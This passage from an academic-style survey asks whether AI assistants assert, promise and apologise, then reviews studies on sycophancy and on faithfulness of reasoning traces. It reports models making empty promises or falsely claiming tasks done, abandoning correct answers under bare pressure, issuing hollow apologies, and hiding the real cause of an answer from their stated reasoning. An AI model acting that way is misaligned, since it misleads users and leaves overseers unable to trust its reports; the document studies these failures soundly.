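Even when someone can properly vouch for a machine, that doesn't settle whether people should act on what it says. In Sparrow and Flenady's example of predictive policing, an expert may truthfully say that a system works reliably, but this leaves open whether officers should use it to justify arresting members of an over-policed minority. They compare a community's acceptance of a machine to common law, in which later judges can overturn earlier decisions, so they think people can cover over the testimony gap but never close it.

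### Whether anything counts as a sanction

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, reach a similar verdict on current systems without relying on faces or remorse. They hold that a system can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function, which roughly means that their purpose is to state how things are, and if the people who deal with the system can sanction it. A language model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, because the function of its output is at most to continue the text in a likely way. Models fine-tuned for correctness, or to keep to their sources, may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn think they still fail the second.

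According to Williams and Bayne (2024) in *Chatting with Bots*, Butlin and Viebahn hold that a speaker can be sanctioned only if hearers keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. People can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings arguably makes a model sensitive to their assessments. But Butlin and Viebahn think losing credibility isn't bad for a chatbot, because it has no interests. To have interests, it would probably need to be conscious or to care about something in itself or its surroundings.

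They defend this last condition with an imaginary thermometer. It has a button that people press when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds to them, but it seems absurd to say that they have sanctioned it, or that it asserts the room is at 20 degrees.

Retraining a model on users' complaints looks much like pressing the button. It also comes too late to affect the assistant in this conversation. Retraining changes the underlying model, but that is a penalty only if the model had some stake in staying as it was.

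Losing users is a real penalty, but it falls on the company behind the assistant, which tracks its reputation and suffers when that reputation declines. Losing users therefore penalizes the speaker only if the company is the speaker.

A correction within the conversation at least reaches the assistant that gave the answer while it can still respond. The tenant writes that the answer was wrong, trusts the next one less, and may get more careful replies, but it is still hard to say what the assistant has lost. Assistants that carry out long tasks are a less clear case. Suppose one is handling the tenant's letters to the landlord, and after a mistake the tenant withdraws permission to send any more, so the assistant cannot finish the job. Whether this is bad for the assistant depends on whether pursuing a goal is enough for caring about that goal, and Butlin and Viebahn do not give a full account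 of interests that would settle this.

### What speakers owe their hearers

A defender of assistants might say that they make quasi-assertions rather than assertions, and that these serve the same purpose. A passenger learns the gate number from an airport loudspeaker whether a person or a computer makes the announcement. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, replies that human telling is different because, when it goes well, the speaker cooperates with the hearer in the sense the philosopher Paul Grice described. The speaker takes the hearer's purpose into account and tries to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Almotahari calls this attitude discursive respect. He argues that partners in a joint project who are shown respect owe it in return, and are free-riding if they don't give it. But nobody owes a language model this kind of respect. Almotahari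 concludes that language models can't have had any for us, and that without the capacity for it they cannot assert.

Almotahari is right that people usually tell each other things for the hearer's sake, and a bored clerk who reads out the rules is no counterexample, because the argument requires only that the clerk could cooperate. But someone who thinks that assistants take users' purposes into account can reverse the argument and conclude that we owe them something. Almotahari defines discursive respect as a disposition to weigh the hearer's goal when deliberating and to act accordingly. An assistant that asks which country the tenant lives in behaves as if it had this disposition. It may not really deliberate, but asking what we owe it is an indirect way to find out. The tenant may owe it nothing simply because it has no purposes of its own to weigh. Almotahari says that free-riding can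 be unfair even when it does not interfere with anyone's goals, but it would still have to be unfair to someone.

Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, also hold that chatbots lack the capacities for respect between persons. They worry that users may violate their own self-respect by treating a chatbot as a moral agent.

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. For Habermas, people who speak to reach an understanding claim that what they say is true, that saying it is right by the norms they share, and that they mean it. Monti argues that each claim depends on a relation to something beyond language: the natural world, a shared social world, or the speaker's own inner life. Chatbots produce sentences of the right form without any of these relations, so Monti calls them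 linguistic machines and denies that they are communicative agents. They can correct a mistake when a user points it out, but they cannot question and revise the guidelines they run on, such as a developer's ban on a word.

Parts of this fit the tenant's case poorly. Lawyers look up tenancy law rather than perceive it in the natural world, and an assistant can look it up too. An assistant can also write a criticism of its own guidelines even though it can't change them, as is true of many employees. Sincerity is a more serious problem. We judge whether people mean what they say by whether their conduct fits it, and Monti holds that a chatbot has no inner states for its conduct to reveal.

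Monti considers whether it would help if a chatbot gave better explanations, showing which of its training sources mattered most to an answer and how, instead of writing text that resembles a typical explanation. Monti thinks this would at least treat the user as someone who deserves an explanation. It would not make the exchange mutual, because the chatbot still couldn't become convinced of anything along with the user.

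### Partial speakers and useful fictions

Williams and Bayne think chatbots fall between asserting and not asserting. They compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what they did today. The toddler may only partly understand the word, and has a shaky grasp of what listeners know and of the rules for telling people things. Williams and Bayne call such a child a proto-asserter, meaning one who is on the way to asserting. They put chatbots in the same category for different reasons. Chatbots can switch between stating facts and telling stories, and they can often defend, explain or retract what they have written.

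Part of their evidence concerns the models' internal activity and bears on Monti's doubts about sincerity. Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity in two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along these patterns made the models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. Williams and Bayne take such states to be at least somewhat like beliefs. If they are right, we can ask whether an assistant's "no" matched its internal state, although having such states does not oblige it to report them honestly.

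They also reply to the thermometer example. A thermometer doesn't assert anything, but it also can't explain or defend a reading, and it understands nothing. If we add those abilities one at a time, they think, it becomes less certain that the thermometer doesn't assert. They also point out that losing credibility isn't bad for toddlers in any robust sense. This somewhat weakens the demand for sanctions, but toddlers plainly have other interests, and a chatbot may have none.

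Williams and Bayne report that Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that anything can be partly a speech act, since promising and betting don't seem to come in degrees. Understanding clearly does come in degrees, so the idea of a proto-asserter describes an assistant's abilities well. It is less helpful for deciding what the tenant may demand, because it is hard to make sense of being partly entitled to a defence of the "no". Parents do hold small children to some of what they say, but they do it partly to teach them, and the child they correct is the same one who will later know better.

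Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's words literally mean nothing, because it has no intention to communicate and doesn't follow the conventions of a language. People learn from it by making believe that it speaks. Mallory borrows an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, in which someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. The listener knows that Italy isn't a boot, but pretending that it is helps them find Crotone on a map. Similarly, a user who asks the voice assistant Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso can treat the reply as if someone had told them, and learn that it is Ouagadougou.

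Mallory's view explains how sensible people can talk to programs without being confused about what the programs are. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, and still asked him to leave the room while she used it. Weizenbaum thought such programs could cause delusions, but Mallory thinks the secretary was more likely imagining a conversation. Williams and Bayne object that this view makes a calculator the same kind of prop as a chatbot, only less convincing. A different problem is that a tenant who turned down a fair settlement because of the "no" has lost real money and is not pretending when they complain.

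The view may also suit some systems better than others. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) reports that Ruyant, who defends a similar fictionalism, limits it to systems trained without direct input from the world. The paper's own position is that a model trained on text inherits the products of people's testimony without their standing as speakers. The model's output can be right within the game of make-believe and still be false about the world.

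### Speaking for the company

On a more familiar model, assistants speak for someone else. Williams and Bayne describe an example from the philosopher Philip Nickel, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for the request. Similarly, an assistant might speak as a proxy for the company that runs it. This would give the tenant somebody to complain to without requiring a theory of machine minds. The model works best where an organisation has clearly endorsed the output in advance, as when a police department lets a system issue traffic fines in its name.

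General-purpose assistants are a harder case, because no one at the company had the tenant's question in mind, let alone an answer to it. Williams and Bayne report a further difficulty from Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy who reads from a script only passes on what someone else says, while a spokesperson with more freedom makes claims about what that person thinks and is answerable for getting them right. An assistant has no script, but if it is more like a spokesperson, we must again ask whether it can answer for its claims.

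Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that the proxy view also leaves out whom a commitment is owed to. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, you owe it to them to be right and to have a reason, but strangers normally have no complaint if you are wrong. Löhr imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that learns its owner's habits over a year. If the owner orders chocolate and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. If Alexa wrongly says that the sun is shining, or promises to turn the oven on at six and forgets, Löhr thinks it would be odd to blame Amazon, which sold a working product that makes mistakes while it learns. The owner expects someone in particular to answer for the remark, but there is nobody to do so. Löhr concludes that we must either extend the idea of responsibility to some chatbots, which he prefers, or admit that we have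 no words for what they do.

Löhr's examples depend heavily on the year of learning. Most assistants do not retrain themselves on each user's corrections, so a company that offers one for legal questions can't blame every wrong answer on a student's mistakes. A company can also owe something to a particular customer. If a housing charity's website assistant misled the tenant, the charity would owe that tenant a correction, much as it would for an error in a leaflet. We are also less short of words than Löhr suggests, since people say that a clock says noon without thinking that it has committed itself. He is more convincing about what the charity can give. It can correct the answer and apologise for it, but it can't supply the reasons behind an answer that nobody there thought of.

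### Apologies, promises and memory

An apology seems to need a continuing speaker even more than a claim does, because the one who apologises should be the one who did wrong. *Chatbot apologies*, by Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, describes a conversation from October 2024 that began with a user telling Microsoft's Copilot that one of its answers "the other day" had been wrong and had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, that it understood the frustration and that the user's trust was important to it. It apologised without knowing what the answer had been about, and then asked for the topic.

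Magnus and colleagues measure such replies against an ideal that the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology. It has twelve features, including that the person responsible accepts the blame, names the principle they broke, feels sorrow or guilt, and promises not to do it again. A rote apology, such as a bank's recorded message to callers on hold, is at the other extreme. Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots can give only rote apologies, however well the words fit the occasion.

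Magnus and colleagues think chatbots couldn't apologise even if they could make assertions. An apology changes a relationship as well as describing it, so the speaker needs a certain standing. The speaker also needs attitudes about themselves. A person who hears someone else say "I am angry" doesn't conclude that they themselves are angry, and a model doesn't come to regret anything by learning to write "I regret" from other people's sentences. According to Magnus and colleagues, Mallory's make-believe doesn't solve this problem. Users can learn something about the world by pretending that an answer about a capital city is testimony, but they normally learn nothing beyond the pretence by pretending that Copilot is sorry. They allow an exception for a chatbot that apologised more strongly for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none, because users could learn something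 from its apologies.

Better memory would solve part of this problem. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) lists statelessness (a model keeps nothing from one exchange to the next) among the technical features that make it hard to assign responsibility. With a record of earlier sessions, Copilot could have looked up the $130 answer, checked it and explained any error. It could also have avoided repeating the error with the same user.

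An assistant's earlier answers in a conversation are part of its input, so lack of memory doesn't prevent it from defending or withdrawing them there. A person with severe amnesia can also tell you that it is raining, and defend or withdraw the claim during the same conversation. Forgetting between conversations is therefore a weak reason to deny that an assistant asserts things, though it is a better reason to doubt its promises.

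Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested promises of this kind in *Empty Commitments*. They define an empty commitment as a promise to act later that nothing in the system's tools or set-up could carry out, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from an assistant that runs only when the user writes. They gave models 293 requests that invite such promises, including reminders, callbacks and things to remember next time. When the models had no tools and no information about their own set-up, four small open models made empty promises or falsely reported the job as done in 45.9% of their replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, did so in 4.4%, but it also graded the replies, including its own. These rates don't measure how often empty promises occur in everyday use. The researchers searched two large public collections of chat logs for similar requests and found none they could use.

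One set-up gave the models a memory that lasts between sessions. An assistant that says "I'll remember that you're allergic to shellfish" can then keep its promise, provided it writes the fact to memory before its turn ends. All the models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes made promises that their tools would have let them keep, but didn't use the tools. Telling the models plainly what their set-up allowed nearly halved the small models' failures where they had no way to keep a promise, but did not help where a scheduling tool was available.

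Memory would not answer Butlin and Viebahn's objection, because it would not give an assistant anything to lose. Magnus and colleagues add that better performance after an apology need not show a change of heart. A stored record also does not establish who made the promise. Suppose the company replaces the model next month, and the new one reads in its notes that the assistant promised to check the lease clause. It can check the clause and even apologise for the delay, like a clerk who takes over a colleague's files. The clerk does this for the office, which made the promise and has a manager who can answer for it. If the assistant is in the same position, the tenant's claim is on the company.

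## Whether assistants change their answers for good reasons

A company can answer for its assistant's promises, but it takes no part in the conversation, so the assistant has to respond to the tenant's objection. Suppose the tenant quotes a statute that makes the carpet clause binding, while another tenant with the same question and the same lease writes only "No, you're wrong." An assistant that responds to reasons should change its answer more readily for the tenant who quotes the statute. Researchers can test this without settling whether assistants have any standing as speakers, because the test measures only how their answers change.

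### A measure of responsiveness to reasons

An objection is sound if it gives a true and relevant reason to think the answer wrong. It is bare insistence if it only says that the answer is wrong. Responsiveness to reasons is then the difference between two rates:

responsiveness = share of answers revised after sound objections − share revised after bare insistence.

If a hypothetical assistant revises 70% of its answers when users raise sound objections and 40% when users merely insist that it is wrong, the gap is 30 percentage points. Ideally, researchers would test each answer both ways, in separate copies of the same conversation, because otherwise the gap might come from differences between the questions.

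One way to measure whether an assistant revises for good reasons is to subtract how often it changes its answer after empty objections from how often it does so after good ones. An assistant that never revises scores zero, and so does one that always revises. A tenant who has found the relevant statute cannot correct the assistant that never revises, even if it is usually right. The one that always revises accepts the statute, but it would have accepted any other objection too, so the tenant can't tell from its agreement whether the objection was good. The score can also mislead when reported alone. An assistant that revises after 30% of good objections and no empty ones scores 30 points, the same as one that revises after all good objections and 70% of empty ones. Anyone using the measure needs to see both rates, because the same score can come from an assistant that ignores most good objections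 or one that gives in to most empty ones.

It also leaves out how well an assistant defends an answer it keeps. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives a medical model three points out of five for holding its position without explaining why the user's suggestion is wrong. For full marks, the model has to explain the clinical basis for disagreeing without becoming rigid.

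In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) built a similar measure and found a further problem with it. They wrote 36 scenarios in fields such as healthcare and finance. To each, they could add either a relevant fact or pressure from someone, such as a manager or customer, who wanted the conclusion that the fact supported but offered no new fact. They then subtracted the effect of pressure from the effect of evidence. On a probability scale of 0 to 100, evidence moved Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, only 0.6 points towards the conclusion, while pressure moved it 8.6 points away. The difference of 9.2 points comes almost entirely from the model's reaction against pressure, though it could be mistaken for responsiveness to evidence.

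The other problem is that the result can depend on what researchers ask the model to do. Evidence affected Qwen3 8B more than pressure did when it had to say whether it supported a conclusion, but pressure affected it more when it had to recommend an action. A model like this might accept the tenant's point about the statute and still write the letter the landlord wanted.

### How assistants respond to bare disagreement

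Early experiments measured only how models respond when a user challenges an answer without giving a reason. In one called FlipFlop, Philippe Laban and colleagues followed a model's answer with a question such as "Are you sure?" *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models reversed about 46% of their answers and that their accuracy fell by 17% on average. Later models differ widely in how often they change their answers. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, hardly ever changed its answer after such a challenge, while Llama 3.1 did so most often.

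Alnasser and colleagues wanted to describe the whole reply, because a model can apologise and keep its answer, or drop its answer without apologising. They wrote 210 questions on health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. A third asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. Each model answered, and a simulated user then challenged the answer in one of six ways:

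- denying the fact ("That's completely false")
- dismissing the evidence ("That's baseless")
- attacking the model's competence ("Your reasoning is flawed")
- appealing to established knowledge ("That contradicts standard interpretations")
- denying its right to advise ("You're not qualified to advise on this")
- warning of harm ("That advice could cause real harm")

Some challenges suit only some tasks, so each factual or explanatory question received three kinds of challenge and each request for advice received five. Mild, medium and strong wordings of each brought the total to 2,310 scenarios, and 14 models produced 32,340 replies. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek V3.2 and smaller open models. In one scenario, close to the tenant's, a user asks what to do about a landlord who won't return a deposit, gets advice, and replies that the model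 is not qualified to give it.

An automated judge, Llama 3.3 70B, coded every reply on four layers.

| Layer | Possible codes | Results over all replies |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to the claim | Maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced | 65.0% maintained, 18.4% modified, 15.1% abandoned, 1.5% replaced |
| Where authority lies | With the model, an outside expert or source, or the user | 75.0% with the model |
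| How the reply treats the user | Validates, stays neutral or resists | 85.1% validated, 2.3% resisted |
| What supports the reply | Bare assertion, reasoning, a general appeal to authority, or a named source | 55.9% reasoning, 12.0% a named source |

To validate the judge, an expert labelled 320 replies by hand. The judge agreed with the expert on 82% of labels, with a kappa of 0.67 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). A second person labelled 100 of the same replies and agreed with the expert on 77.5% of labels, so the judge did about as well as a human coder. The judge did worst at labelling what happened to the claim, with a kappa of 0.52, mainly because slightly modified claims are hard to tell from ones the model maintained. The combined total for maintained and modified claims is therefore more reliable than either figure alone.

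An apology was a weak sign that a model had changed its answer. A third of replies contained one, and 59% of those kept the original claim, compared with 68% of replies without an apology. One model told the user they were right, repeated that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, and apologised for the error. Models also apologised more often when the challenge was stronger, in 23% of replies to mild challenges and 42% of replies to strong ones. A user who reads "You're right, I'm sorry" would still need to check whether the answer has changed.

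Models deferred to an outside expert in 57% of replies giving health advice and 49% of those giving legal advice, but in only 6% of factual replies. Deferring can be sensible, but the model was no better qualified before the challenge. If the tenant needed a lawyer, the model should have said so in its first answer.

GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies and DeepSeek 7B in 40%. Size and general ability did not explain the differences, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the models that gave way most. Individual models also reacted differently to different challenges. GPT-5.2 kept its advice unchanged 24.5 percentage points less often after a warning of harm. Because it abandoned so few claims overall, it must mostly have qualified its advice, which is a reasonable response to such a warning.

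These numbers do not measure whether the models respond to reasons. The researchers used template challenges regardless of the answer, and none offered new evidence. About 96% of the models' initial answers to factual questions were correct, so a model that held firm on those questions was usually right to do so. The study describes in detail how models respond to bare insistence, but it does not compare this with how they respond to new evidence.

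### How much a bare objection should count

If users objected equally often to right and wrong answers, an objection without an argument would give an assistant no reason to revise. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) suggests that this is nearly the case. When an assistant disagreed with a real user, the user pushed back 19.3% of the time if a model acting as judge rated the assistant correct and 23.8% of the time if it rated the assistant wrong. If an assistant is right in 90% of such disagreements, then by Bayes' rule an objection should lower the probability that it is right only to about 88%. In a smaller sample with a different judge, the rates were 14% and 27%, which would lower the probability to about 82%. In both cases, the assistant should recheck its answer but usually keep it.

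An assistant can become less accurate by revising its answers even if it changes wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, show this for yes-or-no questions, where changing a wrong answer always corrects it. Let *a* be the share of initial answers that are right, *h* the share of right answers the model changes, and *b* the share of wrong answers it changes. Accuracy then changes by (1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*, so revision helps only if *b*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If 90 of 100 initial answers are right and the model changes a tenth of those, it must correct nine of the ten wrong answers to break even. At that initial accuracy, revision helps only if the model is more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

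Tang and Lin tested this with questions on medicine, science and contracts, each accompanied by an excerpt that settles the answer. After the model answered, they told it that another assistant, specialised in the field, had given the opposite answer. GPT-5.6 Terra changed 12.6% of its right answers and 22.2% of its wrong ones. To avoid losing accuracy, it needed to be about eight times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. It was less than twice as likely, and its accuracy fell by 8.8 points. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash also lost accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model to pass the break-even threshold, but it changed seven of its 249 answers, so this is weak evidence that it was good at choosing which ones to change.

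A challenge can also help if it makes the model work through the problem again. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) uses the same arithmetic and finds that Qwen3 4B, when it could write a full reply, revised its answers selectively enough to gain accuracy from a bare challenge. It had initially answered 85.9% of the questions correctly, and would have gained at any initial accuracy below 93.2%. So revising after bare insistence isn't always giving in. Even so, the model abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%, so uncertainty cannot explain all of its changes. Alnasser and colleagues cite a finding by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues that models are overconfident in their first answers yet overreact to contradiction, so the same model can seem stubborn in one exchange and compliant in another.

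Small differences in how a user insists also affect whether an assistant changes its answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the statement that the model is wrong from the rival answer that users often supply with it. For short factual answers, the rival answer accounted for almost all of the effect. "You're wrong, it was 1987" is thus much more likely to change the model's answer than "you're wrong", although neither gives a reason. Experiments that use different forms of insistence will report different rates of giving way.

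### Objections that give reasons

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring both rates. When a model's first answer was right, the researchers suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" When its first answer was wrong, they gave it a reference note with relevant evidence. The table shows averages over four sets of questions, and the difference is calculated from the paper's figures.

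| Model | Wrong answers corrected after evidence | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 70.5% | −9.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.1% | 73.6% | −9.5 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.8% | 49.9% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.7% | 17.1% | 36.6 points |

The two Llama models gave up right answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones when given the evidence. But the columns cover different questions, and to correct a wrong answer a model has to find the right one, not just accept the user's suggestion. The differences between the columns are therefore rough, and all four models are small.

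Ma and colleagues also introduced the same notes with "I think", presenting them as the user's own view. All four models made fewer corrections, with Qwen3's correction rate falling from 53.7% to 40.0%. A tenant would probably do better to paste in the statute than to paraphrase it, even though the argument would be the same.

Tang and Lin compared how arguments for right and wrong answers affected Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, wrote a short argument for each side from the same excerpt, and the researchers attributed each to a specialised assistant. When given the argument for the other answer, Claude changed 57.7% of its wrong answers to right ones and 24.7% of its right answers to wrong ones. This 33-point gap suggests that the model is sensitive to which argument is better. However, the comparison includes only 26 wrong answers, and the model may have been less sure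 of those from the start.

A longer argument can persuade a model whether or not the argument is good. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) took questions on which two models disagreed and presented one model's reasoning to the other as a user's objection. The objection included all of the reasoning, about half of it, or only the final answer. Models such as GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 accepted objections more often when they included detailed reasoning, even if that reasoning led to a wrong answer. Models were also more likely to prefer the opposing argument when it came as a user's reply than when they judged both arguments side by side. Some of the failures in conversation are therefore not due to an inability to tell which argument is better.

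Comparing a model's response to reasons with its response to bare insistence is too weak a test, because a model that ignores insistence but accepts any objection containing the word "because" would score very well. Researchers also need to try bad arguments, as Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did in *Truth or Sophistry?*. For each model, they kept only questions that it had answered correctly and on which it had not accepted a false claim stated without argument. They then gave it up to three fallacious arguments for that claim. On one set of questions, DeepSeek V3 avoided the wrong answer in 90% of cases and GPT-4 in 71%. Llama 3.1 405B gave way to equivocation, which switches between two meanings of a word, in about four cases out of five. The arguments could include invented facts, so a model that gave way may have trusted a false premise without making any mistake in logic.

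It also matters whether a model already holds a view. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) had language models play users who tried to persuade an assistant. When the assistant had no opinion, the strongest persuader did only 6.3 points better than the weakest, but argument quality mattered when the assistant already had one. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the hardest assistants to persuade, although it was among the quickest to give way in Alnasser and colleagues' study. How easily a model gives way can evidently vary with the setting, so a single sycophancy score may not predict how it will treat the tenant.

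### Why curing sycophancy can make a model stubborn

Researchers usually explain sycophancy as seeking the user's approval, which models learn to do because human raters reward agreement. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, think this explanation overstates the user's role. In their view, models revise their answers in response to any claims in the conversation, and sycophancy occurs when they give the user's unsupported claim too much weight.

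In one experiment, two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, answered multiple-choice questions that included a claim that a particular wrong option was correct. The models accepted the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it was the user's own belief. They also followed a source more when its stated record of accuracy was higher. Telling a model that only a private grader, and not the user, would see its answer made little difference. This is evidence against the models deliberately trying to please the user. Training on human ratings could still have produced the habit of accepting such claims, since a habit can persist when nobody is there to reward it.

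In another comparison, half the suggested answers were right and corrected a mistake the model had made. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% of those from a credible source, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most of the well-supported suggestions. Sonnet 5 distinguished more between the two sources, with a gap of 20 points compared with Opus 5's 6, but it accepted most of the users' unsupported suggestions. These experiments varied the credibility of the source and not the quality of an argument, so they cannot show how either model would treat the tenant's statute.

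Attempts to reduce sycophancy suggest that giving in to users and accepting good corrections have a common basis. In each of two small open models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero the 1,000 parameters, out of billions, that most supported giving in to users. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources. Ma and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure. The model abandoned its right answers 33 percentage points less often on one set of fact-checking questions, but it also corrected its wrong answers about 50 points less often when shown evidence. Training for both resistance to pressure and openness to evidence only partly fixed this.

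Telling a model to look at the evidence can work better than telling it in general to be firm. Tang and Lin told three models to revise an answer only if the excerpt itself supported the change. When the disagreement came without an argument, this instruction cut the number of right answers the models abandoned from 171 to 76 and usually preserved their corrections. It helped less when the disagreement came with an argument. A model can follow the instruction by noticing that an objection contains no evidence, but when the objection includes an argument, the model has to judge whether it is sound.

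### When there is no right answer

The experiments so far mostly used questions with known answers, but people also argue with assistants about what a government or a family should do. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, studied how groups of models discuss such questions. The topics came from 12 citizens' assemblies, where members of the public meet to discuss a policy. They included climate policy, healthcare and a bridge in the Australian city of Fremantle. Each group had five agents, based on models such as GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Flechtner compared 11 model configurations under three conditions, repeating each topic five times, for a total of 1,980 runs. The agents deliberated in two of the conditions, and in the third they only answered a survey twice.

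The survey asked each agent to rate a list of considerations, such as whether a cost was acceptable, and to rank some policies. Flechtner scored the answers with the Deliberative Reason Index, or DRI, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. For each pair of participants, it compares how closely they agree on the considerations with how closely they agree on the policies:

DRI = 1 − (2/*n*) × the sum over all pairs of |*r*(considerations) − *r*(policies)|,

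where *n* is the number of pairs and *r* is a rank correlation, which runs from 1 if two people put the items in the same order to −1 if their orders are reversed.

Suppose a group has only two people, whose views on the considerations correlate at 0.8 but whose policy rankings correlate at only 0.3. Their DRI is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. They care about much the same things but want different policies, and nothing yet explains why. If discussion brings the correlations to 0.7 and 0.6, the DRI rises to 0.8. If both correlations are −0.5, the DRI is 1, the maximum, because the two people's disagreement about policy matches their disagreement about what matters. A high DRI therefore reflects a shared understanding of the issue, which is possible without consensus. Flechtner gives the index's range as −1 to 1, but a pair whose correlations differ by more than 1 would score below −1.

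The models scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of respect, justification and engagement, close to the 2.98 for people in a European deliberative poll. But their DRI rose by only about 0.03, even when the prompt described good deliberation in detail, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. The models' gain was largest for the bridge, at about 0.24, and their scores fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. The models started with about a third of the diversity of views found among the human participants, and their views moved slightly further apart during discussion, whereas people's views moved closer together.

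Flechtner then gave agents different personas, based on the views of real assembly members, in a pilot of 60 discussions. This made the agents' initial views more diverse than the humans' but did not improve their DRI. The agents came to agree more about the considerations but no more about the policies, whereas people in the assemblies converged more on policies. Flechtner infers that the models tend to adjust their considerations to fit their preferences. But the agents may have kept their policy rankings simply because Flechtner had instructed them to adopt their viewpoints consistently in both the survey and the discussion.

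Flechtner extends the conclusion to ordinary users who argue with an assistant, and holds that a model that "updates its position" has not integrated a perspective far from its own. The group experiments give this limited support, because the index describes relations among participants and no human took part in the models' discussions. Five similar agents also have little to teach one another, while a user can bring experience and values that the model would not have mentioned.

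Flechtner also cites a study of individual models by Francesco Veri and a colleague. The 54 models averaged a DRI of 0.18 when the researchers compared the models' answers with people's, and the people averaged 0.34. This study is closer to the case of a single assistant, but the people had already deliberated and the models had not.

The warning about manners carries over best. An assistant can thank the tenant for a thoughtful point and weigh both sides without changing its reasoning, much as it can apologize without changing its answer. A better test for a single assistant would be to ask it to rate the considerations and rank the options before and after a user's argument. If the argument persuades it that charging the tenant for a new carpet would be unfair, its view of who should pay ought to change too.

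## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An assistant that changes its answer after a good argument may still give a false account of why it changed. Suppose the tenant had asked "Why?" after the original "no". The assistant might offer a justification, arguing that the law forbids charges for ordinary wear and that this carpet is only worn. Or it might explain how it reached the answer, for instance by saying that it relied on a tenants' charity's web page. The tenant may also read the assistant's reasoning trace as a record of how it reached the answer. A justification is good if it supports the claim, but an explanation or a trace is accurate only if it matches how the assistant reached the answer. It is often unclear from the wording whether the assistant is giving a justification or an explanation, since "I said no because wear isn't chargeable" could be either.

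The trace on the screen may not be the one the model wrote. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, point out that products often hide the full trace, show a summary by a smaller model, or display only labels such as "reflecting" and "planning". A tenant who reads the summary has to trust that it matches the trace and that the trace matches the model's actual process.

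### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't observe what made a model give an answer, so they supply a cause themselves and check whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
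3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the trace acknowledges the hint.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct answer always came first. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models then favoured the first option but usually justified their choices on other grounds. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning traces short or inserted mistakes into them, and the effect on the final answer varied greatly from task to task. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. When hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

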